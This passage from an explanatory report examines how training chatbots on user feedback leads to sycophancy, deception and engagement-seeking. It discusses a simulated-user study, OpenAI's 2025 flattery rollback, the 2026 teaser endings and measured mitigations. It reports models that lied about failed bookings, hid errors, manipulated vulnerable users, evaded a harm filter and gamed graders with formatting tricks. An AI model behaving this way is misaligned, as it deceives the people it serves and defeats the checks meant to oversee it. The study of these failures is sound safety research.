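| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

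The tests showed a change when the model had learned to flatter every user openly. Training on therapy talk or political questions raised sycophancy on quiz questions by at least half. But the model that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better.

The test prompts contain no user profiles, so they lack the cue that triggers the model's harmful behavior. In the comments on the team's post, one researcher predicts that adding a gameable user's traits to the prompts would raise the scores substantially. A judge model could also detect overt harm by reading the chatbot's replies to conversations like those in its training data. Outside testers usually can't run that check, because only the company has those conversations.

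### Safety data and filtering

The team tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. One was to mix safety data into every round, using public collections of human judgments about harmless and harmful replies. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behavior, though they did improve the test scores. In the row for therapy talk with safety data, the model's toxicity was a third of the original model's, but it still encouraged users' harmful wishes.

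This result is worse than the earlier formulas for independent data would predict, but those formulas are for independent data that cover the same kinds of conversation as the log. The safety data came from general collections, while the feedback came from users with particular profiles and wishes. A model can behave well in the situations that the safety data cover and still learn to manipulate in others. To correct a habit, independent data probably have to include the situations in which the habit is rewarded.

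The other method was to filter the training data. The team discarded conversations that GPT-4o-mini classified as harmful, whatever the user's rating. For the classification, they tried a simple question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case, and the benefits of the strict cutoff and negative examples were not additive when the two were combined.

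Filtering failed in different ways in different settings. In therapy conversations and political questions, the judge filtered out most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from training data that was largely borderline. The team's post suggests that if slightly more indulgent replies consistently earn higher ratings than slightly firmer ones, the model may learn to be more indulgent than any example it was given. A filter that removes every harmful reply would still leave that difference in ratings among the remaining replies.

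In booking assistance, the judge missed subtler behavior. The filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. When a user wanted a pass to a film festival but worried about the subtitles, the filtered model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. It never mentioned that the ticket system had returned an error. The team had told the judge that users couldn't see such errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but this barely helped.

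In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares such fixes to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each one and the next behavior may be harder to spot. An audience member asked whether a company could train a model to recognize users whose feedback can be gamed and exclude their ratings. Carroll had not tried this but thought it might be possible, since the traits that mark these users sometimes appear in the trained chatbot's reasoning.

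### From approval to engagement

None of these rewards depended on further messages or return visits. The study can therefore support the worry about engagement-seeking only by analogy, or where the behavior that wins approval also keeps people talking.

In booking assistance, the model sometimes acted as if the failed booking had not happened and asked the user for more details. After training with the filter, it told someone who wanted ballet tickets that *Swan Lake* might be too slow, then asked what music and stories they liked. Such questions prolong the conversation without getting the user a ticket, so they fit the definition of engagement-seeking. The model learned to ask them because admitting the error would have lowered its rating. Cursor's Composer also learned to ask needless questions to avoid a penalty, so this behavior has now appeared with both simulated and real users.

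Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. In one case, it wrote that it would validate a drug user's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". In another, it wrote that it wanted a shopper to depend on its opinions. These statements are weak evidence that the model had such goals. The prompt pushed it to keep asking why it wanted each thing, and in the first case it was playing a therapist, for whom keeping patients is an obvious motive to mention. Training had not rewarded the written reasoning or return visits.

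Chai's A/B tests and Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that user approval is more closely related to return visits than to session length. But someone who arrives at a restaurant and discovers that a chatbot invented their reservation will probably stop using that chatbot. Training on return visits might therefore select against lying about bookings while still selecting for flattery that users never detect.

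In therapy talk and booking assistance, the rater's instructions described long and repetitive replies as bad, and the score included a small penalty for length. Whether the simulation favored longer conversations depends on how the team combined the ratings of several replies. According to the paper's description of the algorithm, the team added them, but according to an appendix on the simulated users, it averaged them. If one user leaves after a single reply rated 9, and another stays for two replies rated 5 each, adding favors the longer conversation by 10 to 9, while averaging favors the shorter one by 9 to 5. A developer could choose either method without considering engagement.

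The main runs allowed at most two replies per conversation, so neither method could have made much difference. The team also tried conversations of up to ten replies, but training was unstable and harm did not increase much beyond the level seen with one or two. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. That is plausible, since a chatbot with more turns has more ways to influence its user. But the experiment gives no evidence for it, and strategies for prolonging a conversation need the extra turns most.

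The loop found behavior that safety training had made rare, using only random variation and a label on the best and worst conversations. Closing questions and teasers are already common, and safety training doesn't usually oppose them, so the same loop would probably find them sooner if the reward favored them. However, a real continuation signal would be much noisier than ratings from a model with explicit instructions, which would slow the learning.

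The evidence on accumulation is also limited. Each round started from the previous round's model and trained it on new conversations, and harmful behavior grew over the rounds. But the paper doesn't compare this with training a model for equally long on the first round's conversations, so it can't show how much the new conversations contributed. The simulated users also stayed the same throughout, whereas real users might leave after bad advice, tire of flattery or learn to ask for it.

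### Newer models, simulators and real users

Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behavior increased in those too. They also tried fine-tuning only on the best-rated conversations, which resembles the rejection sampling in Meta's pipeline. The results were similar, so the effect doesn't depend on KTO, but the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

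When the trained models reasoned before replying, they usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) later found similar self-justifying reasoning after reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The largest gap is that the study had no real users, which Williams and colleagues attribute to cost and ethics. They argue that their result requires only a small minority of people to reward harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favorably than average, which gives this some support. Williams and colleagues also cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), in which training on human approval led models to convince people that wrong answers were right. Those people were evaluators, about whom a model normally has no information, whereas a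 chatbot with memory could use what it has stored about its users to mislead them.

Approval from real users doesn't always push models in this direction. When Han and colleagues trained Meta AI on users' heart reactions, the model said goodbye too often. Their reward also included helpfulness and safety, whereas Williams and colleagues relied almost entirely on approval. OpenAI's April 2025 update was closer to Han's set-up in this respect, because it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to other rewards.

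Williams and colleagues suggest a possible link between training on user feedback and real harm. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very dangerous happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train this way, including Chai. But companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people, and there are too few cases to tell the two explanations apart.

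Simulated users have become more sophisticated since 2024. *MUSE* (2026) trains the simulated user itself, rewarding it for how well it plays its character over a whole conversation. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator trained on large engagement logs. On average, it predicts users' reactions more accurately than a general model many times its size, and it improves as each user's history grows from 10 entries to 150. With such a simulator, researchers could rerun the loop with continued conversation as the reward and base the users' preferences on real behavior instead of writing them into a prompt. A company could use the same tool to train a model for engagement before any real users had tried it.

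## What caused two changes in ChatGPT's behavior

In a simulation, researchers choose the reward and know what else went into the model. But a company that runs a chatbot may change its training data, rewards, memory feature and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation) within a few weeks, which makes it hard to tell what caused a new behavior. Two examples are ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 and its teaser endings in March 2026.

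### The flattering update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs ratings and better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The combined model generally did well in offline tests of its behavior, and users in the A/B test liked it, but none of the tests for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night engineers changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

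Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe the same events based on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then compared those in A/B tests. Users preferred the replies of a version called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was "too eager to keep the conversation going" and flattered users too much.

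That objection is the most direct evidence that the update made ChatGPT engagement-seeking as well as flattering. But it is only the impression of people who tried the model, and OpenAI has not published figures on whether conversations became longer.

### Reward, release gate or memory

Three parts of the process could have produced or spread the flattery: the reward, the release gate and ChatGPT's memory of its users.

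The evidence that the reward was to blame is fairly strong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined HH and concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI was more cautious in its later post-mortem, where it called its account an early assessment and said that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. None of these accounts reports a comparison with the same model trained without the new reward.

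An example with invented numbers shows why that comparison matters and how testing each change separately could have missed the problem. Suppose the old rewards scored a flattering reply one point below a frank one, and each of three changes raised the flattering reply's score by 0.4 points. The flattering reply would still score 0.6 points lower with one change and 0.2 points lower with two. With all three, it would score 0.2 points higher, and reinforcement learning would start to favor it. Removing any one change would have prevented this, so each could fairly be called the cause.

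The new reward also can't explain flattery that came before it. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody else had. The late-March version that OpenAI restored in the rollback was also sycophantic, and Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this problem.

Training on user data may still explain the earlier flattery, because GPT-4o had been learning from users' choices since before its release. The fullest account is the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which reply they preferred. Staff called this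 local user preference optimization.

Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. Someone who worked on the model described the resulting rise in daily users as a "'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates. This account comes mostly from unnamed people and does not separate the effect of the preference data from GPT-4o's other improvements.

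The release gate clearly contributed, since OpenAI says it released the model because users liked it. It is less clear whether the A/B tests also selected a more flattering version than the alternatives. The gate selected for flattery if the other finalists flattered users less, but if they flattered users just as much, the habit came from training and the gate only failed to block it. OpenAI could find out by giving each finalist the same prompts and counting the flattering replies.

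The gate also raises a doubt about one of OpenAI's first remedies, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If the company measures that by return visits, HH would have looked good, because it had already won on daily returns. A longer A/B test might have given a different result if people had tired of the flattery.

Memory is a separate possible cause because it can change replies without retraining. A model that has stored a user's beliefs and plans has more to agree with. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory is the easiest of the three possible causes to test, because running HH on the same prompts with and without stored memories would show how much of the flattery depended on them.

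### What OpenAI was aiming for

Training can select for behavior that nobody intended, so all of this is compatible with OpenAI's statement that it does not aim to hold users' attention. In the same post, from August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and wanted to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. It also told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful.

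The commercial reasons for using such feedback remained. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals". Increasing daily users does not require longer conversations, and Chai's tests suggest that the two goals reward partly different behavior, but HH did well on daily use, which the memo targeted.

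### The teaser endings

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model on March 3. It promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and said the model reflected user feedback. Users soon complained about how its answers ended. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a March 7 Reddit discussion involving a user who had asked ChatGPT about a haircut. The answer ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" that stylists make, without saying what it was.

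Commenters in the Hacker News thread *Has anyone noticed the fear-driven prompt suggestions that GPT5.3 makes?* blamed advertising or engagement targets. OpenAI had begun testing ads in ChatGPT in February, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, but the timing is weak evidence of a link.

On March 16, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The note gave no cause. A TechRadar journalist had earlier published instructions that users could add to ChatGPT's settings to stop the teasers, and saw a difference the day after the announcement (*'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*, 2026).

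The launch announcement does not establish what caused the teasers. A model tuned to avoid dead ends might learn to end every answer with an opening for another message, but "dead ends" may have meant unnecessary refusals, and OpenAI did not say what kind of user feedback it had used or how.

### A test without the system prompt

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal post by someone about to join the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that reinforcement learning was not the cause. Its author sent models questions without a system prompt and found no engagement bait in 450 replies from GPT-5 models to "How can I rake my yard?", a question known to draw teasers in ChatGPT. The author also found none in 864 replies from eight models to randomly selected questions from Alpaca Eval, a standard test set. A language model that graded the replies flagged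 three as bait, but the author read them and disagreed.

The second test also counted replies that offered to do extra related work.

| Model | Replies | Offered extra work | Only answered or asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% | 65.7% |
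| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% | 27.4% |

The author also relies on timing. On the ChatGPT website, the answer to the question about raking still included a teaser on March 16 but not on March 17. Judging by complaints on Twitter, several models had started using teasers at the same time, and all had since stopped. A change to a shared system prompt would explain this pattern. The author calls this evidence "pretty speculative" and acknowledges that training might have made the habit easy to trigger.

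### Does the inference hold?

The main weakness is the timing of the tests. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers shows that GPT-5.4 mini and nano became available on March 17, the day after the fix, so the author must have tested those two models after it. The GPT-5.3 replies probably date from after the fix too, because on March 16 OpenAI redirected developers who requested the latest GPT-5.3 chat model to the newest version in ChatGPT. If training had caused the teasers and the update had removed them, this test would have found none.

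The 450 replies about raking would be more informative if some came from GPT-5.3 before March 16, but the post doesn't give their dates or list the models. The remaining replies in the larger test are weak evidence about ChatGPT, since 372 of the 864 came from Google's and Anthropic's models. None of the 126 replies from GPT-5.3 contained bait. The true rate for that version could still be as high as about 2.4%, but even that would be far too low to explain the complaints.

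OpenAI's records also suggest that the March fix was a new model. When the company changed only GPT-5.2 Instant's prompt, on January 22, it titled the release note "System Prompt Update", and the developers' changelog has no matching entry. When it updated the model itself on February 10, it redirected developers to the new version the same day. The March fix followed the February pattern, although OpenAI could have changed the prompt at the same time. Even if the fix was a new model, that doesn't show that training caused the behavior. A new model can remove a habit that a prompt caused, and in April 2025 a new prompt reduced flattery that OpenAI attributed to training.

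Several models could also have started using teasers at the same time without sharing a prompt. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3 and GPT-5.4 Thinking on March 5. If they were trained with some of the same data or rewards, both could have learned to use teasers.

Leaked prompts do little to identify the cause. *GPT 5.3*, an unverified copy of ChatGPT's system prompt dated March 4, tells the model to ask follow-up questions "only when appropriate", which doesn't direct it to write teasers. TechBriefly's *GPT-5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025) reports that an earlier prompt, also unverified, forbade closing phrases such as "if you want, I can". If that prompt was genuine, OpenAI was already using instructions to suppress unwanted offers seven months before the complaints about teasers. In that case, removing or weakening such an instruction could bring back a habit that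 came from training.

The table of offers supports this possibility, at least for ordinary offers. GPT-5.4 mini and nano offered extra work in more than half of their replies without a system prompt, so that habit must come from how OpenAI trained them. It need not come from user data, because the training examples could have contained many offers. Ordinary offers and teaser-style phrasing also overlap, since OpenAI's examples of the latter include "If you want…", which the post's grader could have counted as an offer. In its notes for GPT-5.5 Instant, which replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in May, OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, so the March update had apparently not eliminated them.

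### Comparing models and prompts separately

Three explanations of the teasers remain: the prompt caused them, training caused them, or training created a habit that appeared only with a certain prompt. Changing the model and the prompt one at a time can show which explanation is right. The table shows how often teasers should appear under each explanation, assuming that GPT-5.2 Instant lacked the habit and the fix worked.

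| Explanation | GPT-5.3 before the fix, no prompt | GPT-5.3 before the fix, ChatGPT's prompt | GPT-5.2, the same prompt | GPT-5.3 after the fix, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | Rare | Common | Common | Rare |
| Training alone | Common | Common | Rare | Rare |
| Trained habit set off by the prompt | Rare | Common | Rare | Rare |

Users' complaints correspond to the second column, and the post's larger test most likely corresponds to the last. All three explanations predict the same results in those two columns. Results for the first and third columns would distinguish the explanations, but getting them requires the old model and the exact prompt. Developers could use the first version of GPT-5.3 Instant for only 13 days before OpenAI redirected them to its replacement.

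These comparisons also require few replies. If a model used teasers in 5% of its replies, 60 replies would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

### How OpenAI traced its goblins

A stranger habit shows why the third explanation is worth taking seriously. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. With GPT-5.4, the company noticed that such words were especially common among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt. Replies using this personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as ChatGPT's other replies.

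OpenAI compared replies to the same training tasks that did and did not contain the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored the replies with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Comparing only replies with and without the Nerdy prompt would have pointed to the prompt as the cause. Reinforcement learning rewarded the habit under that prompt, but the habit also spread to replies without it. As goblins became more common under the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

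The habit of mentioning goblins also continued without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples in its fine-tuning data, and describes a feedback loop in which a model's rewarded replies become training examples and make the habit more common. This is direct evidence for the third and fourth premises, though the reward came from OpenAI's designers, not users, and mentioning goblins doesn't prolong conversations.

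### Training with and without the user signal

To show that user data in particular caused a change, a company would have to train the model again without it. Both training runs would start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, data and rewards, except that only one would include the user signal. The company would then compare the two models' replies, using the same system prompt and with memory turned off. Because training involves chance, it would need to train each version several times before treating a small difference as meaningful.

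Retraining the April 2025 update without only the thumbs reward would not show whether the reward caused the flattery by itself. If the changes caused flattery only in combination, as in the invented example, removing the reward would stop the flattery and make the reward look like the sole cause. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions and show whether the reward had much effect by itself. A further run without the older preference comparisons could test whether they had produced the flattery already present in March.

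The company could also audit the user signal the way it audited for goblins. It would take pairs of replies to the same request, one with a teaser or flattery and one without, and check which the reward model scored higher. This needs no new training run and can find a biased reward before release, but a higher score for the teaser or flattery shows only that the reward favors the behavior. The paired training runs would show whether training on that reward makes the behavior more common.

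## Which mitigations have measured effects

A company that has traced a model's habit to its source can change the training data, the user signal, the training method or the release gate. Researchers have measured the effects of remedies at each of these points, but rarely on engagement-seeking itself. Most of the experiments study similar behaviors, such as producing repetitive text, giving misleading sales advice or cheating on math problems.

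### Independent data in every round

In Hardt's analysis, independent data move a model's rate of a habit toward the rate in those data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping or discarding such data. They trained a small language model on a collection of simple children's stories, had it write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. In one series of models, each new collection replaced the previous one in the training set, while in another it was added to the original stories and all earlier collections.

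When new stories replaced the old ones each round, the smallest model's error in predicting unseen stories rose from 1.82 to 2.91 by the tenth round, roughly equivalent to going from six equally likely next words to 18. By the fourth round, the error was 2.39 with replacement but 1.74 when new stories were added to the old ones, even though the original stories then made up only a quarter of the accumulated set. Accumulation also gives a model more text to learn from, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with a growing number of new ones. The error still rose, to 2.18 by the fourth round, so the benefit of keeping the old data doesn't come only from having more text.

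In a simple linear model, each round of training adds some random error. If new data replace the old, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, the *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the training set and contributes 1/*n*² as much squared error as the first. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, never exceeds 1.65 times the first model's squared error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when data accumulate, the final model still does worse than one trained only on the original data.

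These experiments measured the quality of text, and a chatbot can write excellent text while ending every reply with a teaser. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, followed particular habits instead. In each round, they added some examples from people and some from the latest model to a growing training set. Suppose that one training run makes a habit more common than it was in the training data by δ, and that people supply a share *h* of the new examples. If the model's excess over the human data eventually settles at *b*, the training data contain an excess of (1 − *h*) · *b*, and training adds δ to it:

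*b* = (1 − *h*) · *b* + δ, so *b* = δ/*h*

Taori and Hashimoto prove that if no training run adds more than δ, the total excess is at most δ divided by the fraction of new data that is independent. For example, if each run adds at most one percentage point of needless offers, the total excess is at most five points when a fifth of the new data is independent, and two points when half is.

How much independent data helps depends on δ. In one experiment, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labeled as dogs had risen by 0.8 points when models labeled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when they labeled half. Another experiment used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model already labeled 90% of the people as women, and within 16 rounds that share rose to 97% when models labeled 80% of the new images, and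 to 95% when they labeled half. Independent data did little there because a single training run had added 20 points. It would probably do equally little against a hook that users strongly reward.

A developer who trains on replies generated with little randomness should also expect habits to grow faster. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2, an early language model, for 13 rounds on sentence completions. Models wrote 80% of the new completions. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model chose its words partly at random, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When a program searched for the most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was more than their formula allowed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that less random text made replacement far more damaging, with an error of 9.85 by the tenth round.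 If a model would end 60% of its replies with an offer, a program that always picks the most likely ending will end all of them that way.

Neither study let users choose which outputs to keep. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* points out that when users do choose, even a model that initially matches the independent data moves away from them. The best evidence that independent data can limit the effect of such selection is still the experiment by Ferbach and colleagues in which real photographs made up two thirds of each training set. The data also have to cover the relevant situations. Williams and colleagues found that general safety data did not stop their model from manipulating particular users.

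### Limits on long conversations and heavy users

A developer can also limit how many training examples come from one conversation or one person, much as Meta limits the share from any one character. This weakens length weighting. In the earlier example, each opening reply counted once for every turn of the conversation it started, and the odds of a hook rose by half each round. Suppose conversations are equally likely to end after any reply, and the developer counts each opening reply at most four times. Hooks then count 3.11 times on average and plain replies 2.73 times, so the odds rise by only 14% a round. After six rounds, 19% of opening replies end with hooks, instead of 56%. If each opening reply counts only once, the share stays at 10%.

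No published experiment appears to have applied such limits to a chatbot and measured its habits afterward. Jin and colleagues found that data from many users train a better model than data from a few heavy users, which suggests that a limit per user would reduce quality only slightly. A limit per conversation might reduce it more, because long tutoring or programming sessions teach a model things that short ones can't. Neither limit would affect hooks that spread because users rate them highly or because they help a model pass the release gate.

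### Ratings after the consequences are known

People often rate a chatbot's reply before they have tried its advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose delaying the rating until the rater knows the outcome. Real outcomes can take weeks, so the method uses simulated ones. A simulated user talks to the chatbot, acts on its advice, learns the result and only then rates the conversation. The language model that simulates the result doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

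Their main test was a shopping assistant that can see product details hidden from the customer. One version of Llama-3-8B learned from ratings that simulated customers gave right after the chat. Another learned from ratings they gave after finding out whether their purchase met their needs. Then 200 real people, each with a requirement such as an 8K television, used one of the two. Each person's utility score was 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if they bought an unsuitable product, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

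| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most relevant to a release gate. People liked the two assistants equally well at the end of the chat, so an A/B test based on thumbs ratings would not have detected the one that misled them.

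The study provides less evidence about engagement, because participants chose among a few fixed questions and read prewritten replies, so their conversations could hardly become longer. Sycophancy differed slightly between models on a standard test where lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight 0.667.

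Shopping also has an unusually clear outcome. Sharma and colleagues' data on Claude suggest that delayed feedback would reveal a bad breakup message, but perhaps not flattery that the user never recognizes. To detect needless offers, a company could ask users the next day whether they had used what the model offered. The person with the wine stain, who skimmed the household guide and pressed thumbs-up, would probably say they never used it.

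### Rewards that charge for the user's time

A feature is engagement-seeking when its benefit is smaller than its cost in time, yet most rewards leave time out. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, include it. For each possible reply, they simulate the next few turns with another language model as the user, then score the conversation as a whole:

reward = task success − min(*λ* · tokens, 1) + interactivity

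Tokens are the small pieces of text that the user has to read and write, and *λ* is the penalty for each one. A judge model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

On simulated math problems, this training raised accuracy from 11% to 16.5% and cut the text per conversation from 3,400 tokens to 2,370. Wu and colleagues then had 201 crowdworkers write a document with one of three assistants: the original Llama-3.1-8B, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained model. People using the trained model took 10.4% less time than those using the original and were 17.6% more satisfied. They also took 15.6% less time than people using the model with instructions. One person in that group complained that the model asked "the same questions over and over".

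Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a remedy for engagement-seeking as defined here, because it measured both time and what people thought of the result. It shows that a model can learn to ask questions that save the user time. But participants all had to complete at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether the trained model would have let them finish in fewer.

The same paper also found that training increased unnecessary clarifying questions, even though the reward penalized longer text. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 28% of those that were already clear, up from 10% for the original model. It asked about 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

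The formula suggests two possible reasons. First, the interactivity score rewards something close to engagement. If a teaser and the extra exchange it causes add 0.05 to the token penalty but raise the judge's score by 0.1, the reward favors the teaser. Second, the token penalty is capped at 1, so further messages add no penalty once a long conversation reaches the cap. Training a model without the interactivity score, and separately without the cap, would show how much each matters.

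In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), training on simulated conversations consistently matched or beat training on single replies, but only when the simulator behaved enough like a person. A model trained with a simulated user that never gets bored or leaves would learn little about when it is wasting people's time.

Companies could also replace a raw engagement signal with another kind of user reaction. Using predicted joyful replies from users as the signal made BlenderBot less controversial, and ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted made feeds less hostile, though both changes had drawbacks.

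### Staying close to a reference model

The penalty for moving away from a reference model is usually a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference, averaged over the new model's replies. In the length-weighting example, a hook's implied reward was 0.41 higher than a plain reply's. If 10% of the reference model's replies end with hooks, reinforcement learning can raise the share to 14% with β = 1 and to more than 85% with β = 0.1. The penalty therefore slows a habit that the reward favors, by an amount that depends heavily on the developer's choice of β.

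Whether the reference stays fixed also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in theory, resetting the reference to the current model *i* times has the same effect as dividing β by *i*. With β = 1 and six resets, hooks again reach 56%. Resets improved summary quality in most of the paper's experiments, so developers have a reason to use them. But a company that always uses its latest release as the reference has little protection against slow drift.

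Researchers disagree about how much the penalty helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. The penalty raised the chat model's score from the smaller reward model at a given distance from the reference, but it did not raise the gold score. By this measure, a developer could do as well without the penalty by stopping training at the same distance.

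Ackermann and colleagues compared finished models instead, and found larger effects. One experiment measured how often a judge model preferred a chat model's replies over a fixed set of replies. In another, a weak language model graded answers to math problems. Models trained without a penalty learned to add stray brackets and formatting tags that fooled the grader.

| Method | Chat replies preferred (3-billion-parameter model) | True math accuracy (1.5-billion-parameter model) |
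|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization, the method Ackermann and colleagues recommend, steers training away from solutions where a tiny change in the model would sharply change the reward. Tricks like stray brackets tend to be such solutions. Ackermann and colleagues warn that training with this method could still settle on a mistake that covers a broad range of replies. Users' liking for flattery is probably such a case, since it doesn't depend on one lucky detail.

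The right distance from the reference also depends on how much the developer knows about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, in a simplified model of training, that the true gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* the number of comparisons in the training data, *p* the share of possible replies that suit a given request, and σ the spread in the replies' true quality. Once *K* passes the logarithm, moving further from the reference brings no more benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data help slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises the ceiling by at most about 40% if *p* is 1. The measured gains closely followed the predicted curve.

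Except on math problems, which have correct answers to check against, these studies treat the preferences of people, or of a model that stands in for them, as the truth. They therefore count a reward model as wrong only when it fails to predict those preferences. If users sincerely prefer a flattering reply, a reward model that predicts this has made no error by that standard, and millions of thumbs ratings would justify moving further toward flattery. Penalties may stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward model, but there is much less evidence that they protect users when the reward accurately reflects what users like.

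The penalty can also fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that huge errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty, while being no more useful than the reference model. The reward models they tested did not seem to have such errors. A reward that counted messages might, since some people exchange tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot while most exchange a few.

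A penalty also preserves the reference model's bad habits. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had made a model cheat less than the original. Strengthening the penalty undid this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. If the reference model ends most of its replies with an offer, as GPT-5.4 mini did in the test without a system prompt, the penalty makes that habit harder to remove.

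### Penalties for particular habits

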